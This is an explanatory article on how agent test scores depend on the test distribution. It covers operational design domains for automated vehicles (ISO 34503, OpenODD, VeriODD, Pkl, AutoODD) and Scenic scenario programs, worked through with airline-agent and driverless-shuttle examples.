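# Formal languages for specifying deployment contexts and test distributions of AI agents

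## Why a test score depends on the conditions tested

A formal language for deployment contexts is a machine-readable notation in which engineers describe the conditions a system will meet in use and, where they know it, how often each condition occurs. They can then draw test cases from the description and record which conditions the tests have covered. Such a language would be useful for AI agents because a test score is an average over the situations chosen for testing, and the same agent could have scored quite differently on another set.

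### What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on an environment. An airline's agent, for example, looks up a reservation, checks the fare conditions, asks the passenger for a missing detail, and then changes the booking or pays out money, whereas a chatbot might only explain the refund rules. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists memory, planning modules, tools and guardrails among an agent's other parts, and argues that testing the model alone can miss failures such as incorrect use of a tool.

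Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses fairly standard vocabulary in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The agent attempts it in an environment, which for the airline would be a database of flights and reservations plus the tools for reading and changing it. Where the job involves conversation, a second language model often plays the customer. A grader then scores the attempt. It may use the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent stops. These can conflict, since an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, evaluators usually let the agent try each task several times.

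Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

A test score also depends on the scaffold, the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks (published sets of tasks for comparing systems) and estimated how far the rankings reflected lasting differences in performance. On a scale where 1 means no noise, rankings of complete systems, model and scaffold together, reached 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models reached only 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. The machine the test runs on also affects the score. In internal experiments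 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical computing tasks, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. In what follows, "the agent" therefore means the whole system, and the conditions of a test include the computing resources as well as the wording of the tasks.

### The score as an average over situations

Write $s$ for a situation: what the customer wants, what the records contain, which tools the agent has and what it may do with them. Write $m(a,s)$ for the average result of agent $a$ in that situation. If the grader only passes or fails an attempt, $m(a,s)$ is the probability that the agent passes. Finally, let $P$ be a probability distribution over situations, which gives each situation a frequency so that all the frequencies add up to one. The expected score of the agent is then

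$$\text{score}(a,P)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[m(a,s)]=\sum_s P(s)\,m(a,s).$$

An agent's overall score is the average of its success rates in different situations, weighted by how often each situation comes up. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, arrive at the same quantity by imagining two draws, first a task from a population of tasks and then one attempt by the agent at that task. They point out that the success rate on a task depends on the agent and the grader as well as the task. The score can therefore change when either the agent or the mix of tasks changes.

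An evaluation draws its situations from a test distribution $P_{\text{test}}$, while the situations users bring follow a deployment distribution $P_{\text{deploy}}$. The evaluation estimates $\text{score}(a,P_{\text{test}})$, which need not equal $\text{score}(a,P_{\text{deploy}})$, the agent's score in deployment.

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent handles only two kinds of request. It succeeds on 95% of simple booking changes and on 40% of refund requests where the records conflict (for example, the passenger's receipt and the database show different fares). These numbers are invented for illustration.

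| Kind of request | Success rate | Share of the test | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple booking change | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Refund with conflicting records | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| **Expected score** | | **89.5%** | **73%** |

The same agent has an overall success rate of $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.895$ in the test and $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 0.73$ in deployment. An airline that used the test score as a forecast would expect 105 failures per thousand requests but would get 270.

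Subtracting one score from the other shows where the difference comes from:

$$\text{score}(a,P_{\text{test}})-\text{score}(a,P_{\text{deploy}})=\sum_s \big[P_{\text{test}}(s)-P_{\text{deploy}}(s)\big]\,m(a,s).$$

Here the gap is $0.3 \times 0.95 - 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.165$. A gap can arise only if the shares differ and the agent does better in some situations than in others. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time on both kinds of request would score 95% under any mix. This matters when deciding which conditions to write down, because a test can differ from deployment in thousands of ways that don't affect the result. The state of the records does affect it, while the passengers' surnames presumably don't.

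The mix of requests can also change which agent scores higher. A second agent might complete 85% of the simple changes and 70% of the difficult refunds. It would score 83.5% on the 90/10 test, six points below the first agent, but 79% in the 60/40 deployment, six points above it. The two agents score the same when a quarter of the requests are difficult refunds, so the airline needs at least a rough estimate of that share to choose sensibly between them.

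If the evaluator publishes a success rate for each kind of request, the airline can correct much of this itself by weighting those rates by its own share of each kind. But the 40% is an average over many sorts of refund request, and the airline's may be harder than those in the test. Worse, the test may omit some requests entirely. If passengers also ask the agent to rebook a party of twelve after a cancellation, and no test task resembles that, then $P_{\text{test}}$ is zero for that request and the evaluation contains no estimate of $m(a,s)$ to reweight.

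### Why more tests from the same mix do not help

Testing more requests from the same mix would not bring the score closer to the deployment figure. Suppose the evaluator draws a thousand requests from the 90/10 mix, and the agent tries each once and passes 895. The usual 95% confidence interval then runs from about 87.6% to 91.4%, well above the deployment figure of 73%. Ten thousand requests would give a narrower interval around the same 89.5%.

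Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of statistical uncertainty. An agent's results vary between attempts at the same task, and its success rate varies between tasks. Repeating attempts reduces the first source of uncertainty, but only adding tasks reduces the second. Both concern how far a score may fall from the average for the population the tasks were drawn from. Milletarì and Kundu write that extra attempts "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

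The American standards agency NIST draws a related distinction in its announcement *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, and NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on a set of science questions but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy does not measure what the airline needs to know, because questions similar to the benchmark's are a different population from questions similar to its passengers'. Hardy and colleagues warn of the same limit in their own reliability figures, since a result that carries over to new tasks of the same kind does not show that the benchmark represents real uses.

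### Benchmarks as lists of tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the dominant way of evaluating agents is to average their success over tasks. A benchmark is usually presented as a list of tasks, and the headline result is the share the agent completed. In a list of 50 tasks, each counts for one fiftieth of the score. These equal weights define a test distribution, whether or not the designers thought of them that way. The list usually comes without a statement of the population that the tasks represent.

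The airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, has 50 tasks. Some are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the right response is to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a trivial program that returned empty responses. It passed the impossible tasks by doing nothing and scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. This was partly a flaw in the grader, which could not distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence. But the program scored as high as 38% because 19 of the 50 tasks could be passed by doing nothing. If only five could, the same program would have scored 10%.

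An earlier audit also found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks on the list, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. The agents they compared on both sets were markedly more accurate on the 26. Most of that rise probably comes from removing tasks with wrong answer keys. But dropping almost half of the tasks also changes which kinds of request remain, and without a description of the original population, it is hard to say how much that contributed. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since released corrections to the original tasks.

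A successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), selected its tasks more deliberately. For its telecom domain, it used a program to combine small faults (airplane mode left on, roaming switched off) into 2,285 troubleshooting tasks, then cut these to 114, chosen to balance the kinds of customer problem and the number of faults in each task. This balance helps show where an agent fails, because rare and difficult combinations get a fair number of tests. But the average score over the 114 tasks is a forecast for a phone company only if its callers' problems happen to occur in the same proportions, and there is no reason to expect that they do.

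Random sampling from a defined population is also uncommon in the wider field. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, most of them simpler than agent tests. They treat a benchmark's items as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good result on it is weak evidence about performance on problems with awkward numbers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the occupations in the American labour market and found that the benchmarks focus heavily on programming.

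A skewed test set is the right choice for a developer looking for faults. Anthropic advises developers to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, and to build tests of new abilities around tasks the agent still struggles with. But the resulting average can mislead someone else who reads it as a prediction for their own customers, and a list of tasks alone does little to prevent that mistake.

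Official guidance addresses the mismatch in general terms. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to reflect the conditions of use "as far as is practical". For a customer-facing application, that means approximating the prompts, interaction style and complexity of real use. Agent evaluations are outside the document's formal scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. An evaluator who followed the advice would still have trouble proving it, because the guidance doesn't provide an agreed way to write the conditions down.

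Car and aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier, since nobody can test a vehicle on every road in all weather. They write formal descriptions of conditions and draw tests from them. One such description is the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work.

For AI agents, this leaves two questions. Can a developer describe an agent's conditions precisely enough that an outsider could independently check which of them an evaluation covered? And would the same description let that outsider see where the test differs from deployment? For example, could an airline see that difficult refunds make up 40% of its requests but only 10% of the test?

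## The operational design domain: stating where a system is meant to work

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International. It defines an ODD as the conditions that a driving system, or a single feature of one, is designed to handle. These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ASAM, an association that standardises file formats and software interfaces for carmakers, gives two examples. A slow shuttle's ODD might be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system's might be four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

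ASAM insists that a feature has only one ODD. A motorway system that works by day and by night has a single ODD covering both. This way, the question of whether the engineers designed the feature for a given situation has only one answer.

The main international standard, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), applies chiefly to levels 3 and 4 on the industry's automation scale. A level 3 system drives by itself but may prompt a person to take over, and a level 4 system can bring itself to a safe stop. A level 5 system can drive everywhere, so ISO treats its ODD as unlimited.

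### Three related domains

Suppose a town wants to buy a driverless shuttle that its maker designed for main and local roads, in daylight, with no more than light rain. Engineers would distinguish four domains here.

| Term | What it contains | For the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Every condition that the chosen attributes can describe | Any mix of road, light, rain and speed, including motorways at midnight |
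| Operational design domain | The conditions the maker designed for | Main and local roads, daylight, at most light rain |
| Target operational domain | The conditions in the place where the buyer will use it | The town's streets, with dark winter evenings and heavy showers |
| Current operational domain | The conditions around the vehicle right now | A local road at ten past three, in drizzle |

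The first row follows Shakeri's *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), but usage varies. ISO uses "operational domain" for any set of conditions someone wants to describe, including artificial ones for a test, while ASAM uses it for the world as it actually is. Shakeri's definition is the easiest to work with formally because it makes the ODD part of the operational domain.

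A buyer mainly needs to compare the ODD with the target domain. ISO is not very clear about how they relate. Within one clause, it describes the target domain as often larger, then the ODD as generally larger, and finally either as possible. They can also overlap without either containing the other. For example, the maker may have designed the shuttle for 70 km/h roads that the town doesn't have, while the town has dark evenings that the shuttle can't handle. ISO expects the maker to add safety measures for conditions in the target domain that fall outside the ODD, such as those evenings. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), a European glossary entry, lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms of ODD. A town that followed it couldn't use these terms to distinguish the conditions the shuttle was designed for from those on its own streets.

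### The domain as a yes-or-no condition

Shakeri turns these notions into sets. An attribute $A_i$ is one named condition, and $D_i$ is the set of values it can take. The operational domain is every combination of values:

$$\text{OD}=D_1\times D_2\times\dots\times D_n.$$

Take road type, with the values motorway, regional and rural, and the presence of a pedestrian, which is true or false. The operational domain has six elements, such as (rural, true). The current operational domain is whichever of the six describes the vehicle's surroundings now. An ODD specification is a condition, $\text{Spec}$, that is true or false of each element, and the ODD contains the elements for which it is true:

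$$\text{ODD}=\{x\in\text{OD} : \text{Spec}(x)=\text{true}\}.$$

A system restricted to motorways without pedestrians has an ODD containing one of the six elements. Adding speed as a third attribute makes the number of elements infinite, so they cannot be listed. The specification stays short, which is why Shakeri distinguishes the text from the set it defines.

Writing the condition as a formula also forces decisions that ordinary English leaves open. Shakeri's example starts with a sentence that allows the system to operate at up to 60 km/h on motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited". The formula instead requires that "no pedestrian is present". The two conditions differ when a driver whose car has broken down walks along the hard shoulder. The law prohibits pedestrians there, so the situation is inside the ODD under the sentence but outside it under the formula. The formula also requires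 a speed below 60 km/h, which excludes a car travelling at exactly 60.

### Attributes in ISO 34503 and rules in OpenODD

A specification needs a vocabulary of attributes, and ISO supplies one as a tree with three main branches. Scenery elements have a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A bridge that opens for boats is scenery because its location is fixed, even though its state changes. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

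An ODD that allows a broad attribute also allows everything under it. If a maker allows rainfall without qualification, that includes a cloudburst. If the system can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the ODD has to state that limit. Similarly, naming a zone includes everything in it except what the maker explicitly excludes. Users may add their own attributes if they say how to measure them and don't contradict the existing ones.

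The machine-readable counterpart is OpenODD 1.0, which ASAM (2025) released in April 2025. It is a data model that specifies how a taxonomy (the tree of attributes) connects to rules that include or exclude conditions, and how to write both in several formats. These include YAML (a plain-text format of names and values that both people and programs can read), spreadsheets, and OpenSCENARIO DSL (a language for describing driving scenarios). Users can translate a specification from one format into another. OpenODD can also express target and current domains, so a town could publish its own conditions in the notation the maker uses.

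No taxonomy will ever list every relevant condition. ASAM accepted this in the concept paper that preceded the standard and asked for a weaker form of completeness, in which every attribute in the taxonomy has a sharp boundary between inside and outside. If a specification omits an attribute, a permissive reading lets that attribute take any value, while a restrictive reading allows only the conditions listed. The same file can define very different domains under the two readings, so it has to state which one applies.

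### A small ODD and two situations

The shuttle's ODD needs four attributes: road type, light, rainfall and speed. Suppose the maker also wants a lower top speed in the rain. ISO gives the example of a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. In the YAML notation of VeriODD, a checking tool described below, the specification looks roughly like this:

```yaml
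basic_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: [main_road, local_road]
    light: day
    rainfall_mm_per_h: "< 2.5"
    speed_km_per_h: "<= 70"

too_fast_for_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rainfall_mm_per_h: "> 0"
    speed_km_per_h: "> 40"

shuttle_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND: [basic_conditions]
  EXCLUDE_OR: [too_fast_for_rain]
```

The first block lists conditions that must all hold. The second describes a combination, and the third block accepts the first and rejects the second. In symbols, the shuttle is inside its ODD when

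$$\text{basic}\ \wedge\ \neg(\text{rain}>0\ \wedge\ \text{speed}>40).$$

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | main road | main road |
| Light | day | day |
| Rainfall | 1 mm/h | 1 mm/h |
| Speed | 35 km/h | 55 km/h |
| **Result** | **inside** | **outside** |

Both situations satisfy the first block. Situation B fails because it combines 55 km/h with 1 mm/h of rain. That speed would be fine on a dry road, as would that much rain at a lower speed, so a checklist with one row per attribute would have passed situation B. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British forerunner of the ISO standard, warns of this weakness in tables and gives an example of a written rule that can deal with it: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

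The shuttle can get back inside its ODD by braking, since speed is an attribute it controls. It can't do anything about the rain.

The file doesn't mention snow. Under the permissive reading, the maker has just declared the shuttle fit for a blizzard.

### What software can check

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates YAML specifications into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make all the formulas true together. Z3 returns "satisfiable" if it finds such values and "unsatisfiable" if it can show that none exist.

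The main example is a parking assistant. It supports spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, but excludes spaces that have a puddle or snow on the surface and are also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. The test situation is a snow-covered, 13-metre space on a curve, on the shoulder. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" because the space meets the supported conditions but also matches the excluded combination. When the user selects only the supported conditions, the result changes to "satisfiable". Checking parts of an ODD separately in this way shows which rule excluded a situation.

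The tool can also check an ODD for contradictions without being given a particular situation. If somebody copied a minimum speed of 80 km/h from a motorway product into the shuttle's file, no speed could satisfy both that rule and the 70 km/h maximum, and the solver would report the conflict. But this check only detects an ODD that no situation can satisfy. A minimum of 50 km/h would pass because the shuttle could still drive at 50 to 70 km/h on dry roads, even though the rule would exclude every rainy situation, where the maximum is 40 km/h. To detect that problem, the user has to add the condition "rainfall above zero" and run the solver again.

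Rafie and colleagues ran 145 tests comparing the translator's output with the expected output, and they checked up to 5,000 situations against ODDs with six and with a thousand variables. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results are good evidence that the translation works and that speed is not an obstacle. They also tried the tool on a manufacturer's own specifications, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing these, so outsiders can repeat only the public examples.

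Another kind of mistake is a value that makes no sense. Khastgir's sample ODD allows bends with "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]", which literally means a radius of less than two millimetres. The limit was presumably meant to apply to curvature, which would allow bends with a radius above 500 metres. A program would apply the limit as written and reject every real bend, while a human reader corrects the error without noticing it.

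Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, use Pkl, a configuration language from Apple that can catch many such errors as the engineer writes. A Pkl template gives each field a type and a permitted range, and the researchers turned ISO's taxonomy into such a template. An engineer fills it in and must supply a value for any field without a default, such as which side of the road traffic drives on, before the program will produce a file. In their demonstration, the speed limit must lie between 0 and 30. When they entered 31, the program did not generate the ODD and pointed to the line with the violated rule.

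However, the number 30 in the example has no unit. Khastgir illustrates rain-dependent speed limits with 70 and 40 miles per hour, and ISO later used the same two numbers in kilometres per hour. An engineer who copied them from the wrong document would get the limits wrong by 60%, and a range check on numbers without units might not detect the error.

Skoglund and colleagues also want to link tests to the conditions they exercise. With a typed ODD, software could check whether a scenario stays within bounds or generate concrete test cases that do. The researchers say they have only partly achieved this. Pkl provides the structure and validation, but the logic for generating tests and comparing ODDs is future work. Engineers also still have to make sure that each field in the template has the same meaning as the corresponding term in ISO's taxonomy.

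### Conditions that are hard to place

A vehicle can start a trip inside its ODD and leave it on the way. ISO expects the system to compare current conditions with the ODD and predict an exit early enough to react. It can then ask a person to take over, continue in a reduced mode, or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as pulling over and stopping. The shuttle must therefore behave sensibly outside its ODD, at least until it has stopped. So ISO wants tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, including a test of whether the system does not start where it shouldn't.

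Some ODD boundaries depend on past conditions. For example, ISO allows an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. A vehicle thirty seconds into a downpour is then inside its ODD, while another that has been in the same downpour for three minutes is outside, and a snapshot of the surroundings doesn't distinguish them. Engineers can still use the usual yes-or-no condition if they add an attribute for how long the heavy rain has lasted, which the vehicle then has to time. Shakeri leaves such time-dependent rules to later work.

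Attributes that the vehicle cannot measure are more troublesome. Shakeri's example is a car without a smoke detector. Its makers could leave smoke out of the specification, but the permissive reading would then allow any amount of it. They could instead write "no smoke", but the car couldn't tell when it had broken that rule. ISO requires makers to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still inside the domain, which rules out writing "no smoke" unless somebody else, perhaps a dispatcher, supplies the information.

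Missing measurements can also make a solver's answer misleading. VeriODD's membership check tests whether the ODD and the current situation can both be true. If the parking assistant has detected that it is on the shoulder but has no reading for the surface, the solver can pick a dry surface, which satisfies all the rules, and return "satisfiable". This result shows only that the car *may* be inside its ODD. To show that the car is inside its ODD on every possible surface, the software has to test whether any surface would put it outside, and get "unsatisfiable".

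Even a rainfall limit needs careful definition. Khastgir notes that rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so a weather radar's average may be well below the rate at the car. A limit of 2.5 mm/h is incomplete until its author specifies the time and area over which to average. Snow is harder to specify. Khastgir grades it by how far a person can see through it, but this measure applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths as the human eye. Radar, for example, might work well in snow that blocks a camera's view.

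Some conditions are harmless alone but dangerous together. Khastgir mentions heavy rain with a strong breeze. Rules for such combinations are easy to write, as the shuttle's rain rule and VeriODD's snowy shoulder both show, but engineers must first identify the dangerous combinations, which is harder and which a formal language can't do for them. Fifty attributes form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and engineers will have thought about only a few of them.

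### The domain the system responds to

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, by Ryan and McDermid, raises a more fundamental objection to the whole approach. Engineers describe a domain in terms that matter to people, such as fog, road markings and cyclists, but a machine-learning component receives arrays of numbers and has learned its own way of dividing them up. It may easily handle conditions that are difficult for a person, yet fail on something no person would think to mention.

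In one of their examples, an image-recognition model labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly reclassified her and each time lost track of where she was heading. Ryan and McDermid think that more detailed ODDs and more tests of unusual cases would "at best" close a few more gaps. They also worry that the extra detail would create false confidence.

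In the small ODD above, a dry main road by day at 35 km/h is the same element whether or not a bus is painted on the wall, as in the street-art case. Yet the system may succeed without the painting and brake for no reason with it. So the four attributes don't determine its success rate, just as the airline agent's success rate on "refund requests" was an average over many different requests. An engineer can add an attribute for murals only after someone discovers that murals matter.

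Ryan and McDermid propose systematically probing the trained model to work out the domain in which it actually performs, then comparing that domain with the human description. Engineers would address the gaps with other safety measures where they can, and retrain only where a gap is serious. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Somebody would have to translate the model's internal distinctions into terms that safety engineers can use, and retraining may change the domain and make the analysis out of date.

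The objection seems right that being inside the ODD is poor evidence that a system will cope. It is much weaker against using the ODD as a record of what the maker undertook to handle. If the shuttle brakes for a painted bus on a dry main road in daylight, the ODD shows that it failed in conditions the maker had accepted.

### Domains inferred from failures

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a method close to this questioning of the model. It treats the system under test as a black box and uses a language-model agent to look for the conditions in which the system fails. The agent picks one keyword from each of several categories, software turns the keywords into an image, and the system passes or fails. A statistical model (a set of Gaussian processes) uses the results to estimate a failure rate and how uncertain that estimate is. In a set fraction of steps, the statistical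 model overrides the agent's choice and directs the search to where it predicts failure.

They first tested this on handwritten digits in ten colours, which gave 100 combinations of digit and colour. They trained image classifiers on data with deliberate gaps. One training set had no 7s, another had no cyan digits, and a third lacked ten random pairs of digit and colour. The search found the failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the gaps were scattered. This is a limitation if many failures in practice are isolated cases like the painted bus.

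The second test used AirTrack, a system that spots other aircraft from camera images. Three times of day, four levels of cloud, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather gave 1,440 combinations. The search found failures faster than a version that made random choices at the override steps. But the researchers had not planted these failures, so they could not tell which ones the search missed. An image generator produced the scenery, so some failures may come from the artificial images rather than the weather they show. A few of the combinations are also odd, such as a thunderstorm in a clear sky.

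A human expert still chose the five categories. AutoODD can discover that fog over mountains is a problem, but it can't discover that a reflection on the lens is one, because no category covers it. Martin and colleagues hope to remove this restriction in later work. For now, their method answers only part of Ryan and McDermid's objection, since it measures where the system fails but describes the result in the engineers' own terms.

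An inferred domain also can't replace a stated one. The maker states an ODD before the tests, so the system can fail inside it. A domain inferred from failures summarizes how one version of the system performed. If the maker redraws the ODD to exclude each failure, the system will have a perfect record inside its domain no matter how it performs.

Changing an ODD after a test is still often the right decision. If the shuttle turns out to miss pedestrians at dusk, the maker should end its operating day earlier. ISO expects ODDs to grow and shrink during development. To judge the test results, an outsider needs the version in force before the tests and a dated list of the changes since. Pkl doesn't keep such a history by itself, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, so the maker has to store the file in a separate version-control system.

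## Scenario programs: how a short text defines many test cases

The shuttle's ODD classifies situations as inside or outside it, but doesn't supply any situations to test. For testing, engineers need many descriptions of how events unfold, including what other road users do and when. A scenario description language lets them define a set of concrete test cases in one short program. Some programs also specify how often each case occurs, while others leave this to the software that runs them. Only a program that specifies these frequencies can define the test distribution by itself.

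### Four levels of description

ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter of its OpenSCENARIO DSL standard, distinguishes four levels at which people describe a scenario, such as a van cutting in ahead of the shuttle.

| Level | What it contains | The van |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language that no machine can read | "A van moves into the shuttle's lane just ahead of it, and the shuttle has to brake." |
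| Abstract | A formal statement of what has to happen | On any road with at least two lanes in one direction, a van starts in the lane beside the shuttle and ends in the shuttle's lane, ahead of it |
| Logical | Named quantities with ranges | On Mill Road, the shuttle drives at 20 to 40 km/h, the van at 30 to 50 km/h, and the gap after the lane change is 5 to 20 metres |
| Concrete | One value for everything at every moment | The shuttle drives at 30 km/h and the van at 40 km/h, the gap is 8 metres, and both follow fixed paths |

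Only the concrete scenario is ready to run. The others each allow many courses of events. ASAM calls the set of courses that a scenario allows its legal space. One scenario is more concrete than another if its legal space is a subset of the other's.

Going from the functional to the abstract level takes human judgement, and the standard contains an accidental example of how this can go wrong. The code of one abstract scenario specifies a road with two or more lanes and a cut-in on the right, but the explanation beneath it describes "more than two lanes" and a cut-in from the left. Software runs the code, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would misunderstand the test.

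Logical scenarios have a different weakness. Their ranges are usually independent, so some combinations of values may be physically impossible. For example, a scenario might combine a steady speed of 5 km/h, a duration of two seconds and a distance of ten metres, but a car at that speed covers only about 2.8 metres in two seconds. Abstract scenarios can include the relation between speed, time and distance as a constraint, so software can reject such combinations before anyone runs them.

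### A Scenic program, line by line

*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a language for describing still scenes, mainly to produce images for training and testing vision systems. Placing a dozen cars completely at random gives useless images, with cars facing sideways or overlapping, so the language is meant to describe sensible arrangements while leaving the details to chance. A longer paper of the same name (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) added behaviour over time. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, which means that its programs can contain random choices and give a different result on each run.

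The program below, adapted from their examples, describes a badly parked car that pulls out as the shuttle approaches. Current versions of Scenic use `new Car` where the 2020 paper has `Car`.

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior PullOut(trigger):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < 5:
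        take SetBrakeAction(1)

ego = Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()

place = OrientedPoint on visible curb
skew = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = Car left of place by 0.5,
    facing skew relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut(Range(10, 25))

require (distance from ego to parked) > 30
require[0.8] (distance from ego to parked) < 40
```

The `model` line loads a world model, which is a library with the road map and definitions of cars, pedestrians and common manoeuvres. The language itself contains only general geometry, so a program like this one can run in any driving simulator that has a suitable library.

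`ego` is Scenic's name for the vehicle at the centre of the scenario, here the shuttle. In a real test, the shuttle's own software would drive it. The program doesn't specify the shuttle's position, so the library's definition of `Car` places it at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic.

`place` is a random point on the part of the kerb that is visible from the shuttle. It is an `OrientedPoint`, so it has a direction as well as a position, and it takes its direction from the road. `left of place by 0.5` uses that direction to put the car half a metre out from the kerb. The distance runs to the car's side rather than its centre, so the car's position depends on its width, which depends on the model. Scenic's interpreter works out the right order for these calculations.

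The `skew` line picks 1 or −1 with equal probability and multiplies it by an angle between 10 and 20 degrees. The car therefore points 10 to 20 degrees to the left or right of the traffic direction. A variable holds a single draw, so a second parked car that also used `skew` would stand at the same angle. Giving the cars independent angles requires a second draw.

In the `PullOut` behaviour, the parked car waits until the shuttle is within a trigger distance, which the program draws from the range 10 to 25 metres, and then sets off along its lane. The interpreter checks the `interrupt` condition at every time step. While the shuttle is less than five metres away, the car brakes fully, then resumes lane following where it left off. Interrupts let an author add a complication to a library behaviour without rewriting it.

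The last two lines are requirements. The hard one excludes every scene in which the parked car starts within 30 metres of the shuttle. The soft one requires a distance below 40 metres in at least 80% of scenes.

### The distribution behind the program

Without the requirements, the random choices give each possible scene $x$ a probability $\pi(x)$, called the prior. A hard requirement keeps only the scenes in some set $R$. Fremont and colleagues define the meaning of the program as the prior conditioned on $R$:

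$$P(x)=\frac{\pi(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x\in R]}{\pi(R)}.$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[x\in R]$ is 1 for scenes that meet the requirement and 0 for the rest, and $\pi(R)$ is the prior probability that a scene meets it. Dividing by $\pi(R)$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. For example, if a program draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires it to exceed 0.5, the result is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

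Conditioning can change things the author wasn't thinking about. Suppose only two conditions vary. It rains in 20% of scenes, and the parked car pulls out when the shuttle is either 10 or 20 metres away, with equal probability. An engineer decides that nobody could stop within 10 metres on a wet road and excludes that combination. A thousand draws would on average give:

| Scene | Drawn | Kept | Share after the requirement |
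|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 10 m | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Rain, 20 m | 100 | 100 | 11.1% |
| Dry, 10 m | 400 | 400 | 44.4% |
| Dry, 20 m | 400 | 400 | 44.4% |

Rain now occurs in 11% of the tests, although the program still contains the figure 20%. The tests would therefore include too little rain to represent a town where it rains 20% of the time.

According to Fremont and colleagues, the soft requirement `require[p]` enforces its condition with probability $p$ and ignores it otherwise, which guarantees that the condition holds with probability at least $p$. This is true only if the software decides once per scene whether to enforce the condition and keeps that decision while it redraws. Suppose rain has the same 20% prior and the program adds `require[0.5]` for rain. If the software decides once per scene, half of the scenes must be rainy and a fifth of the other half happen to be, so 60% are rainy.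 If it decides again after every rejected draw, it accepts all the rainy draws and half of the dry ones, so rain makes up only $0.2/(0.2+0.4)$, or a third, of the accepted scenes.

Some requirements don't appear in the program. By default, Scenic requires that objects stay inside the workspace, don't overlap and are visible from the ego vehicle. Suppose the library also requires the whole parked car to be on the road, which ends at the kerb. If a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is half a metre from the kerb, turning it by more than about 13.5 degrees puts a corner over the kerb. On a straight road, Scenic would reject every larger angle, so a program that specifies 10 to 20 degrees would produce only angles between 10 and about 13.5 degrees.

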